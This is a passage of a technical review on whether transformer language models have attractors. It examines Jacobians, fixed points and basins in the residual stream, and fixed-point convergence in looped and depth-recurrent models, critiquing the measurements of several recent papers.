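Suppose a token is at $(4,0)$ and a layer adds $(1,3)$, which splits into a rescaling part $(1,0)$ and a turning part $(0,3)$. The rescaling part alone doesn't turn the token, and the turning part alone moves it to $(4,3)$, a turn of 37 degrees. Together they move it to $(5,3)$, a turn of 31 degrees, so the two parts affect each other in a finite step.

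Mudarisov and colleagues first compared the turning part of the attention output with the token's actual turn across the block. The angular deficit, which is 1 minus the cosine between the two, averaged 0.41 in GPT-2 and 0.63 in Llama-3-8B, the lowest and highest values among the six models. The actual turn is by definition proportional to the sum of the attention and feed-forward turning parts, so any feed-forward part that points in a different direction from the attention part produces a deficit. The researchers therefore treat the deficit as an attribution measure rather than an independent prediction. If the two parts were perpendicular, these averages would imply a feed-forward part about 1.4 times as long as the attention part in GPT-2 and 2.5 times as long in Llama-3-8B.

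They then kept only one part of every feed-forward output and measured the model's loss on ordinary web text. Keeping only the turning part raised the loss by 0.07 to 1.72, depending on the model. Keeping only the rescaling part raised it by 7.19 to 12.96, about as much as removing the feed-forward layers.

This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the rescaling part occupies just one of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's vectors, and keeping a single random direction would probably do similar damage. The increase in loss from removing the rescaling part is more surprising. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 1.72 multiplies perplexity by 5.6, so the length of the vector matters a great deal in at least one model.

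The most direct evidence on clustering comes from the diversity of the directions,

$$D=1-\|\text{mean of }u\|^2,$$

which equals 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs, counting each token's pair with itself. It is 0 if all tokens point the same way. Mudarisov and colleagues measured it before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward layer. Attention often lowered it and the feed-forward layer often raised it again, though not in every layer or model.

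In their equation, attention and the feed-forward layer act on the same state, but in most transformers the feed-forward layer acts on the state after attention has updated it. To test this simplification, they measured how much attention's update affects each feed-forward layer's output, then gave selected layers the earlier state instead. This raised GPT-2-large's loss by only 0.02 when done in the 18 least sensitive layers, but by 0.29 when done in just four of the most sensitive layers.

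### Basins or saddles?

To look for attractors, Mudarisov and colleagues reduce the system to a single token. They assume that the tokens it attends to point roughly the same way, so attention returns $W_{OV}u$. A direction is critical if the layers only rescale it:

$$W_{OV}u+\alpha\,\Phi(u)=\rho\,u.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the feed-forward layer and is 1 in the trained model. Stability depends on the Jacobian

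$$J=P_u\big(W_{OV}+\alpha\,D\Phi(u)-\rho I\big),$$

restricted to directions perpendicular to $u$, where $D\Phi$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\Phi$. Because time is continuous here, the direction is an attractor if every eigenvalue of $J$ has a negative real part. If some real parts are positive and others negative, it is a saddle.

For example, let the combined output multiply the three coordinates of $u$ by 2, 1 and 0. Four ReLU neurons can do this without any attention. The critical directions lie along the axes:

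| Direction | $\rho$ | Eigenvalues of $J$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(\pm1,0,0)$ | 2 | −1, −2 | Attractor |
| $(0,\pm1,0)$ | 1 | 1, −1 | Saddle |
| $(0,0,\pm1)$ | 0 | 2, 1 | Repeller |

A feed-forward layer can also create a region that states cannot leave. Take all directions within an angle $\Delta$ of one neuron's value $w_p$, where $\Delta$ is below 90 degrees and all values have length 1. States that start inside stay inside if

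$$\alpha\,m_p\sin\Delta>M_p+\alpha\sum_{q\ne p}C_{pq}.$$

On the edge of the region, $m_p$ is the neuron's weakest activation, $M_p$ is attention's strongest turning push, and $C_{pq}$ is the largest absolute activation of another neuron $q$. The left side is the weakest inward pull, and the right side is the strongest possible outward push. The region must contain a critical direction, but that direction need not be an attractor, so states inside may never settle.

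The condition is hard to meet. With $\alpha=1$, $m_p=1$, $\Delta=30°$ and $M_p=0.2$, the other neurons' largest activations must add up to less than 0.3. If 400 other neurons were active, as in the sparser layers that Geva and colleagues studied, their largest activations would have to average less than a thousandth of neuron $p$'s activation. The condition ignores cancellation between neurons, so such regions may exist without meeting it. Mudarisov and colleagues present it as a proof that such regions are possible, not as a description of typical layers.

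They searched for critical directions in GPT-2, GPT-2-large and two Pythia models:

| Layers included | Attractor-like | Saddle-like | Repeller-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 15 | 73 | 12 |
| Feed-forward only | 8 | 118 | 14 |
| Both | 8 | 116 | 16 |

They conclude that feed-forward layers preserve variety mainly through saddles rather than stable basins. However, adding the feed-forward layer raised the share of saddles from 56% to 94% in Pythia-1.4B but lowered it from 74% to 62% in GPT-2.

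These directions are only approximate, because the search accepted any point where the turning part was at most 5% of the whole output. There may be no true fixed point nearby, hence the labels "attractor-like" and "saddle-like". One should also expect saddles in a space with many dimensions. If the example had 768 coordinates with different multipliers, it would have two attractors, two repellers and 1,532 saddles without any training. The counts would be stronger evidence of what training does if the same search on random weights gave a different result.

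Mudarisov and colleagues also used real activations to reconstruct the tokens' motion in a few of the directions along which the activations vary most. Movement towards and away from the centre was nearly balanced, and the estimated eigenvalues often indicated rotation and growth. These results fit tokens passing through a region better than tokens settling in a basin, although a basin could still exist in the directions the reconstruction left out.

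## Do ordinary trained models show attractors across their layers?

Nobody has shown that an ordinary trained transformer has attractors across its layers. Researchers have found that some disturbances lose their effect as they pass through a model, and that texts on the same subject have similar vectors in certain layers. Attractors could explain both findings, but so could simpler mechanisms. For example, the residual stream vector grows longer with depth, which makes a disturbance of fixed size relatively smaller.

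### Rotation and recovery in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts looked for attractors in their 64 recordings of the residual stream along the depth of Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia samples. For each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates, they plotted the value against its rate of change across the recordings and counted the curve's full rotations. The curves averaged 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layer order. They liken the curves to unstable periodic orbits, which are loops that a system leaves after even a slight disturbance.

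This kind of plot produces rotation by construction, though. The horizontal position is the value and the vertical position is its rate of change, so a point above the axis moves right and a point below it moves left. Any value that rises and falls therefore circles clockwise. Consider a random walk of 64 values, with independent, normally distributed steps, and let the rate of change at each value be the average of the steps before and after it. Successive steps have opposite signs half of the time, and each reversal adds on average a net $1/\sqrt2$ of a clockwise half-turn. The paper's formula sums 62 changes of angle, which gives

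$$62\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac12\approx 11$$

rotations, about as many as in Llama. If we shuffle the points together with their rates of change, the count for the random walk also averages zero, because every order is then as likely as its reverse. A shuffled count near zero therefore doesn't distinguish Llama's layers from a random walk.

Fernando and Guitchounts also found that most coordinates were strongly correlated from one recording to the next. Skip connections alone would produce this correlation. If a layer adds to a coordinate an unrelated number with half the standard deviation of the existing value, the correlation between old and new values is still $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.89$.

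Their second experiment tests more directly whether disturbed states return. They found the two directions in which the recorded vectors varied most, laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane spanned by those directions, and moved the state to each grid point. They followed it through the next 12 recordings. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered best. States moved at layer 0 often ended far from the undisturbed path, and those moved at layer 31 did even worse.

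These results don't match the paper's abstract, which places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. In a short conference version with the same design, Fernando and Guitchounts report a pull towards the original position at layers 0 and 7, but not at later layers, and call the result preliminary. The two versions may differ because the longer one measures recovery partly by distance from the undisturbed path, while the shorter one describes the direction of movement.

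The experiment used a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Each grid point had average values in the other 4,094 directions, so moving a state there erased most of its information about the prompt. The two-dimensional plot can't show whether the model restored that information. The poor recovery at layer 31 is unsurprising because only one block remains.

### Disturbances in a growing stream

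Fernando and Guitchounts found that the token vectors grew longer with depth. Suppose a perpendicular disturbance of length 5 is added to a vector of length 10, turning it by 27 degrees. If later layers add 90 units in the original direction to the disturbed and undisturbed vectors, the angle between them falls to 3 degrees, although they are still 5 units apart. Even if the disturbance had grown to 20 units, the angle would be only 11 degrees.

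The smaller angle affects the model's computation because layer normalisation removes length, so the next layer receives almost the same input in both cases. But no layer has corrected the disturbance. If a later layer subtracted the same 90 units, the angle would return to 27 degrees. An update that adds the same vector to every state has an identity Jacobian and no fixed point, so it can't have an attracting fixed point.

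The same arithmetic explains why successive vectors became more similar in direction with depth even though the steps between recordings became longer. A perpendicular step of 5 turns a vector of length 10 by 27 degrees, but a step of 20 turns a vector of length 100 by only 11 degrees.

A drift shared by all states can also look like recovery in a plot of arrows. Suppose the undisturbed state starts at 0 and every state moves 3 units to the right. A state displaced to −5 moves to −2, which looks like a return towards 0, while a state displaced to 5 moves to 8. Both are still 5 units from the undisturbed state, which has moved to 3. Researchers therefore need to compare each displaced state with the undisturbed state at the same layer, not with the undisturbed state's starting position.

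### Flat regions in the output

*Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* measures how much a disturbance changes the model's output. It takes the last token's vectors after the first layer, $A$ and $B$, from two prompts and replaces $A$ with the mixture $A+\alpha(B-A)$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. For each mixture, it runs the remaining layers and measures how far the final vector moves from its undisturbed value.

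For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending with "in" instead, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped and levelled off. For similar prompts, it changed steadily. The researchers interpret the flat stretches as two stable regions with a sharp boundary between them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. The change was almost linear in randomly initialised models and sharpened during training, so training formed the boundaries. Mixing vectors after the seventh layer also produced a jump, though a smoother one. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

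A stable region in this sense need not be a basin of attraction. The function

$$f(x)=5+\tanh(10x)$$

sends almost all negative numbers to about 4 and almost all positive ones to about 6, with a sharp boundary at 0. It has two flat output regions, but applying it again sends both 4 and 6 to 6, so it has only one attractor. The experiment also changed only the last token's vector. Later attention layers could still read the unchanged vectors of the earlier tokens and copy information about prompt $A$ back in, which would flatten the output near $A$ without any basin.

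In a follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotate the vector towards another direction while keeping its length constant. They disturb the second layer and measure the response at the second-to-last, because earlier work had found that the flat regions become more pronounced when more layers separate the two. Keeping the initial length constant separates the effect of direction from that of length, but the stream can still grow in later layers, which would make the disturbance relatively smaller.

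Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, instead move a state around a full circle centred on the origin. They pass every point on the circle through a few layers and measure how fast the output changes with the angle. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the output changed slowly near states from real text and fastest about 90 degrees away. They call the slow areas attracting basins.

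States from real text also differed from artificial states with similar statistics. On a circle through two real states, each state had its own slow area, with a fast stretch, or barrier, between the two areas. Artificial states generally shared one slow area. The barrier's height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Artificial states tended to shrink in layers where real ones grew. After more layers, the artificial states' growth rates approached those of real states, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

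However, their basins are slow only relative to the rest of the circle. If the output moved 3 units per unit of input near a real state and 10 units elsewhere, the plot would show a basin even though every disturbance there tripled in size. The measured speed also includes changes in the output's norm. The norm grows modestly near real states and sharply in the surrounding area, which may explain part of the contrast in speed.

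Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the basins affect what the model does. Llama can be switched from English to Chinese by adding the difference between the average states for the two languages. With the best fixed strength, this produced a Chinese next token at 74.8% of positions in general web text and a token from another language at 8.2% (the rest, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language). Choosing the strength for each token so that the state landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring area raised the first figure to 77.9% and lowered the second to 6.6%. The slow areas therefore contain useful information about the model's behaviour, whether or not they attract states.

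### Concepts as attractors

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) makes the stronger claim that layers act as contractions towards a separate attractor for each concept. Its first example uses 28 prompts about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and The Lord of the Rings, seven for each world. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3.1 8B's states at layer 24, the prompts form four groups, although they have almost no keywords in common.

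They estimate each attractor as the mean of its group's states. When they convert the Harry Potter mean into scores for the next token, the highest-scoring tokens include "wizard", "Hogwarts" and the pound sign. This shows that the mean contains information about the subject, but not that other states move towards it, because any group of vectors has a mean.

Chytas and Singh choose the layer at which the groups are furthest apart relative to their internal spread. That layer is 24 for the fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages, 18 for literature and 27 for natural languages. This finds the clearest clusters, but states should also stay near an attractor once they reach it, and a separation that peaks at layer 18 of 32 is lower in the layers after it.

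They measure separation with cosine similarity, which has the same problem as measuring angles in a growing residual stream. A large component shared by two vectors pushes their cosine similarity towards 1, as with $(10,11)$ and $(11,10)$ in the dispute over layer normalisation. If the layers add the same vector to the states of all prompts about one world, those states can form a tight group by this measure without getting any closer together.

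To connect the groups with dynamical systems theory, Chytas and Singh fit a map $\phi(v)=Mv+t$ for each concept. They choose the matrix $M$, the vector $t$ and the number of times to apply the map so that it best carries the states at layer 0 to those at the chosen layer. But they require $M$ to be a contraction, so the fit cannot test whether the layers contract. Even if the real distances between prompts doubled, the procedure would still return a contraction, with a larger error. A fairer test would fit $M$ without this requirement and check on new prompts whether it shrinks distances.

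The fit is also very flexible. For vectors with 4,096 entries, $M$ has about 16.8 million entries, while the final states of seven prompts provide only 28,672 numbers to fit them. Since a contraction has just one fixed point, a single such map can't produce several concept attractors. The model would need to apply a different map for each concept, and fitting the maps separately doesn't explain what would determine which one it applies.

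The practical results don't depend on this theory. In one application, a model that has learned facts about 200 invented authors must refuse questions about some of them. Chytas and Singh block an answer when its state is too similar to the stored mean for a forbidden author. They compare this guardrail with several trained methods, including ECO, which corrupts the embeddings of prompts that a classifier flags. The first number in each cell below measures how useful the model remains on other questions, and the second measures how much its answers overlap with the forbidden ones.

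| Method | 1% of authors forbidden | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 97.67 | 62.67 / 97.67 |
| Chytas and Singh | 62.67 / 0.48 | 61.20 / 10.33 | 61.34 / 19.54 |
| ECO | 62.57 / 3.32 | 62.57 / 7.62 | 62.35 / 6.94 |

The guardrail needs no training and no examples of permitted questions. It performs best on the smallest set, while ECO does better on the larger two. It detects similarity, so it requires states about the same author to be close together, but not to attract other states.

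### Jacobians of trained layers

Jacobians show directly whether a layer shrinks small disturbances. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated them exactly for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. In Llama, the share of expanding directions was lowest in blocks 5 to 19, but even there 17–30% of the eigenvalues (roughly 700 to 1,230 out of 4,096) were larger than 1 in absolute value. An attracting fixed point can't have any eigenvalues that large. This mixture of expansion and contraction resembles the saddle-like critical directions that Mudarisov and colleagues found.

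About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, which means that the layers rotate disturbances as well as stretching or shrinking them. The high percentage is weak evidence of an effect of training, because a random real 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks to follow disturbances through the whole model. They summarised each product by its effective rank,

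$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions. If all the singular values are equal, the effective rank is the number of directions. In Llama, it was 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. In OLMo, the value for the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training produced much of this concentration.

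They conclude that only about seven directions in Llama survive from start to finish, but the effective rank doesn't establish this. A matrix with singular values 100, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.003, although it shrinks nothing. A low value can mean that the layers greatly amplify a few directions, and another of their experiments supports this reading. When they removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian, which can amplify disturbances without affecting the eigenvalues, Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4 and the overall size of the product fell by several orders of magnitude.

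Later blocks had Jacobians closer to the identity. A block whose Jacobian is close to the identity neither pulls nearby states together nor pushes them apart much. The growth of the residual stream would contribute to the trend, because a layer that normalises its input responds only to the input's direction, and a disturbance of fixed size changes the direction of a longer vector less. All these measurements treat the last token as if it could attend only to itself. The eigenvalues are those of the average of 1,000 Jacobians, and may differ from the eigenvalues for any individual text.

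Another summary is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of stretching per layer. If $s$ is a singular value of the product of $L$ Jacobians, the exponent is $\frac1L\ln s$. For the two matrices $J_1$ and $J_2$ from the opening example, which together quadruple a disturbance, the largest exponent is $\frac12\ln4\approx0.69$. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also defines these exponents from the singular values of the full Jacobian.

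Farid measured the exponents in two small Pythia models at several points in training, averaging over eight prompts. Individual layers became more sensitive to disturbances as training went on, though the deepest layers of Pythia-70M first became less so. But the directions that successive layers stretched most became less aligned, and the model as a whole stretched disturbances only moderately, so sensitive layers don't imply a sensitive model. The weaker alignment fits Fernando and Guitchounts's finding that one block's main output directions overlap with the next block's main input directions about as much as random directions would.

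Some related measurements can't settle questions of stability. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calculates exact Jacobians for feed-forward and normalisation layers and averages their squared singular values. If a layer doubles disturbances in one of eight directions and erases them in the other seven, the average is $4/8=0.5$, which suggests contraction even though disturbances in one direction grow.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "detached" Jacobians, which hold the nonlinear factors fixed at their values for one input. For $f(x)=x\cdot x$, holding one factor fixed at $x=0.8$ gives a slope of 0.8, but the true slope there is 1.6. A detached Jacobian can therefore reproduce the model's output for that input but incorrectly indicate whether nearby inputs move together or apart.

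### Trajectories of correct and incorrect answers

Several recent papers detect faulty reasoning from the path a model's state takes through its layers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) uses a detector that reads the states a frozen model produces for a question and each candidate answer, then picks the answer most likely to be correct. On the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Challenge, a detector that used only the changes between layers chose correctly 62.2% of the time. A simple classifier that read the state at a single layer reached 68.6%, so the changes between layers leave out useful information about where the state is.

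The researchers therefore added the state's direction at six layers and a coarse region, found by assigning the state to the nearest entry in a learned list. They first divided every vector by its length, because the stream's growth would otherwise mainly reveal the layer number. On benchmarks outside the training data, the combined detector improved accuracy by up to 12% over the version that used only changes. Its regions help classify answers, but the experiments don't test whether nearby states enter a region and stay there.

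*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures changes both across layers and from one generated token to the next, and compares them between correct and incorrect answers. Two other papers track changes only over the course of the generated text. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats each sentence of a model's reasoning as one step, and *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) follows the final layer's vector over token positions. A state that persists over several sentences would be evidence about generation, not about attraction across layers.

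### Tests that would identify an attractor

A researcher can disturb a state partway through the model and compare it with the undisturbed state at every later layer. The final output alone can't identify the cause, but the layers in between can:

| Cause of a small change in output | Distance between the states | Distance relative to stream length |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction towards the undisturbed path | Shrinks | Shrinks |
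| Shared drift in a growing stream | Stays the same or grows | Shrinks |
| Later layers ignore the disturbed direction | Can stay the same or grow | Can stay the same or grow |

To test whether a cluster of related texts is an attractor, the disturbance should push a state out of the cluster in directions along which the texts do not already differ. If the cluster is an attractor, the state should return and stay there in later layers, but there is no reason to expect this if the texts are close together only because they share a topic.

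When only one token is disturbed, attention can restore its information from the other tokens, so the experiment should also be repeated with their influence held fixed or removed. Finlayson and colleagues did something close to this by removing all the context except a marker at the start of the text.

To show that a model has several basins, researchers need to disturb its states by different amounts. A state should return to its original path after a small disturbance, but cross a boundary and settle near another path after a larger one. Even a model that passed all these tests would only have paths that attract nearby states over a limited number of layers.

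## What happens when the same weights are applied again and again?

A transformer that applies the same layers to its state repeatedly can have attractors in the textbook sense. Several trained language models of this kind settle close to fixed points, but at least one keeps drifting, so repeating the weights does not guarantee convergence. A loop can also run outside the layers, as when a program feeds a model's output back to it as input.

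### Loops and equilibria

A looped transformer usually has three parts. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, turn the tokens into vectors $e$. A block of shared layers then runs several times, and a few more ordinary layers, the coda, turn the result into predictions. In many models every pass through the shared block reads $e$ again, which is the input injection mentioned in the opening section. If $S$ is the effect of the shared block, then

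$$x_{t+1}=S(x_t,e).$$

The weights and $e$ stay the same at every pass, so the fixed points for each text are the solutions of $x^*=S(x^*,e)$. By the eigenvalue test from the opening section, a fixed point is an attractor if the Jacobian's spectral radius there (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1.

Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, solve this equation directly instead of running a chosen number of passes. To train them, one has to know how the solution changes with the weights $\theta$. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

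$$\frac{dx^*}{d\theta}=(I-J)^{-1}G=G+JG+J^2G+\dots,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of $S$ with respect to the state and $G$ its derivative with respect to the weights, both at the fixed point. The path that led there does not matter. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, point out that keeping only the first $b$ terms leaves an error of $J^b$ times the full derivative. If $J$ is the number 0.5, two terms give 75% of the derivative and five give 97%. Training a loop through only its last few passes approximates the same sum once the state is near a fixed point.

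Some looped models don't fit this description. The models in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) apply each layer twice before moving on to the next. The larger model has 27 stored layers, and its rule changes after every second step, so it is no more autonomous across its depth than an ordinary transformer.

### A separate fixed point for each layer

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions with written solutions. They ran each loop for 128 passes and measured how far each layer's output at every pass was from its output at pass 128.

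| Model | Passes in training | Reads the input again | Normalises the stream itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 32 | Yes | After every addition | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | Yes | No | Settles quickly |
| Parcae 770M | 8 | Yes | No | Settles quickly |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | No | After every pass | Keeps drifting |

The retrofitted model was built from layers of an ordinary Llama model, then trained further as a loop. The other three were trained as loops from the start.

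The measured distance is zero at pass 128 by definition, so the evidence that the state settles is how early the distance falls. Shrinking steps alone would not show that it settles, since Ouro's steps also became small but its state did not settle. In a sequence whose $r$-th step has length $1/r$, for example, step 128 is shorter than 0.01, but the next 128 steps still add up to about 0.69.

In a loop with several layers, the stream keeps changing within each pass even after it has converged from one pass to the next. Suppose the first layer sends $x$ to $0.5x+3$ and the second sends $x$ to $0.5x$. One full pass sends $x$ to $0.25x+1.5$, which has the fixed point 2. Once the state reaches 2, the first layer moves it to 4 and the second moves it back to 2 on every pass. If each layer were applied repeatedly on its own, the first would settle at 6 and the second at 0, so neither 2 nor 4 is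 a fixed point of either layer. Blayney and colleagues prove that if a loop has a fixed point, so does the same loop started at any other layer. They call the resulting cycle of states a cyclic fixed point.

As the state settles, so does attention, because a layer uses the same query and key weights at every pass. Its attention pattern can therefore change by at most a constant multiple of the change in its input. Over the first eight passes, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other passes, even in Ouro, whose patterns drifted later.

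### Why reading the input again helps

For models that leave the stream itself unnormalised, Blayney and colleagues separate the linear part of the update from the rest:

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+C\,e+R(x_t,e).$$

The matrix $A$ carries over the old state, $C$ adds the input $e$, and $R$ contains the nonlinear contributions of the layers. Without $R$, the state converges from any starting state if the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1. In one dimension with $A=0.5$ and $C=1$, for example, it approaches $2e$, which depends on the input but not on the starting state. Without input injection, the skip connections carry over the whole state, so $A$ is the identity, its spectral radius is exactly 1, and the linear part leaves the state unchanged.

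A second reason to inject the input is that, without it, the text can only select among basins that the weights have already fixed (see the opening section). If the loop were a contraction, there would be only one basin, and running the loop long enough would erase the text's influence.

The spectral radius of $A$ is 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in a retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in a retrofitted OLMo-2. A factor of 0.5 per pass shrinks a difference about a thousandfold in ten passes. Blayney and colleagues also report 0.24 for Huginn, but caution that the equation does not hold for a model that normalises its stream, so the value does not explain Huginn's convergence. For the other models, a radius below 1 only partly explains convergence, because stability depends on $A$ plus the derivative of $R$. For example, if $A$ is 0.5 and $R$ has a slope of 0.8 at the fixed point, the total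 is 1.3 and disturbances grow.

The same team also tested untrained 12-layer loops, with random weights and the normalisation arrangements of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models. Most arrangements settled with injection, though Ouro's did not, and none settled without it. Some appeared to converge by cosine similarity, but only because the stream kept growing, the same effect that complicated the measurements on ordinary models. A loop can therefore have fixed points before training. Training then determines where those points lie and whether they are useful for prediction.

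Ouro differs from the other trained models in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of its drift. A better experiment replaced $A$ in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with a single number $\rho$. Versions with different values of $\rho$ were trained using eight passes on average and never more than 16, then run for up to 128. With $\rho=1$, the stream kept growing and perplexity rose once the number of passes exceeded the trained range, while with $\rho=0.25$ both stayed steady.

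The effect of extra passes also depends on how the model was trained. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five passes and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by over 25% when training had sent gradients back through all five passes, but by at most 2% when it had sent them through only the last two. A plausible reason is that full gradients can fit the weights to exactly five passes, while truncated gradients train the last passes to improve whatever state they receive.

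Varying the number of passes during training also helps. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with four passes every time. Its loss was 1.97 at four passes but 2.50 at 16. A version trained with a random number of passes had a loss of 1.89 at four and 1.88 at 16.

### Tokens that settle at different times

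Logan then followed individual tokens in a second, 57-million-parameter model, which he trained on web text with about eight passes on average. After each pass, he compared the model's next-token probabilities with those from the previous pass using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Pass | Average KL divergence from the previous pass | Tokens still changing (KL above 0.001) |
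|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | Nearly all |
| 8 | 0.00054 | 10% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

The prediction for the median token had settled by about the sixth pass. Whitespace settled earliest and content words latest. The state vectors also moved less and less, so they were settling along with the predictions. Loss fell from 3.80 after one pass to 3.20 after eight, then stayed level up to 32 passes.

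Stopping each token once its predictions barely changed took an average of 4.94 passes per token and gave the same loss as running eight passes on every token. A linear classifier trained to predict when to stop needed an average of 7.99. The saving is theoretical so far, because the test computed all the passes and discarded the unneeded ones. These results come from a single training run.

In Huginn, Huang and colleagues count a token as settled once its vector changes by less than 2% at every later pass they observed. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and its settling time was only 0.14. With a causal mask, a token's update depends on the tokens before it, so the value it approaches keeps changing while they change. Suppose the first token follows $a\leftarrow0.5a+1$ and the second follows $b\leftarrow0.5b+a$. Then $a$ approaches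 2 and $b$ approaches 4, the same limit $b$ would have if $a$ had been 2 from the start. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for updates that are contractions in the token's own state.

This result leads to a practical test of convergence. When a looped model generates text, it normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens separately for every pass. If those tokens have settled, the keys and values from the last pass can replace the others. According to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, this replacement barely affects Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but makes Ouro's collapse. This difference is consistent with the distances that Blayney's team measured. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Huang's team trained with a fixed number of passes and full gradients, the replacement lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%.

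### Orbits and slow oscillations

The states of a few tokens never settle. Huginn's developers had noticed that some kept circling, in what they called orbits, and others slid slowly in one direction. Blayney and colleagues searched for both behaviors in every token of the GSM8K test set. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens showed one or the other. The share rose to 0.14% with a long system prompt that gave the model a persona, but only to 0.05% with padding of the same length, so the prompt's content seems to matter as well as its length. The retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens.

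These figures count only large orbits. The search labels a token as settled if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in at least 90% of the passes. A token could therefore circle forever within 18 degrees of its final state and still count as settled. The researchers chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages depend on them.

Oscillation might be part of the computation, or it might only delay the end. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied this in two small looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Near a fixed point that encodes a correct solution, they split the remaining displacement into a slowly oscillating part $u$ and everything else, $v$. In FPRM, $u$ changes sign at every step:

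$$u_{t+1}=-r\,u_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=M\,v_t+c\,u_t.$$

Suppose $r=0.9$ and $M=0.5$. On its own, $v$ would shrink to less than a hundredth of its size in 7 steps. But $u$ keeps affecting $v$ and takes 44 steps to shrink as much, so the rest of the state settles at the slower rate.

To check this in the trained models, Park and Rusch waited until the state was near the fixed point, removed $u$ once, left $v$ unchanged and let the loop continue. The state settled sooner, by about as much as the equations predict, and the answer stayed the same. The equations agreed similarly well with the results for HRM, where the slow part spirals instead of changing sign. At this late stage the oscillation only delayed settling. But when they kept suppressing it in FPRM before the answer had stabilised, performance fell, so the early motion seems to help find the solution. They tested cases in which the oscillating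 part was the slowest, so it is still unclear how common such delays are.

They also designed a model in which part of the state can rotate without affecting the answer. The model stops when rotation is the only motion left. On a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles, it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. FPRM met its stopping rule on every puzzle, but 8.9% of its answers were wrong, so a settled state may not encode a correct solution.

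### Autoencoders that restore training examples

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, so its output can serve as the next input. If it reproduces a training image exactly, that image is a fixed point, but not necessarily an attractor. The identity function, for example, reproduces every image exactly, so applying it repeatedly never repairs a damaged one.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2020 that training an autoencoder with far more parameters than it needs to fit its data can turn the training examples into attractors. Applying such a network repeatedly to a damaged training image can restore the original. Most large language models learn to predict the next token rather than to reproduce their input, so low training error does not make their training texts fixed points in the same way.

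### Paraphrases that alternate

Repeated paraphrasing feeds a language model's output back to it. Wang and colleagues started from 1,000 English sentences, 400 Chinese sentences and 300 English paragraphs. In each of 15 rounds, the model produced ten candidate paraphrases, and the most probable one became the next input. They measured the edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between each text and the one from two rounds earlier, then subtracted the average distance from 1. The resulting score, $\tau$, is 1 if every text exactly matches the one from two rounds earlier. For English sentences, $\tau$ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.72 for Llama 3 8B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

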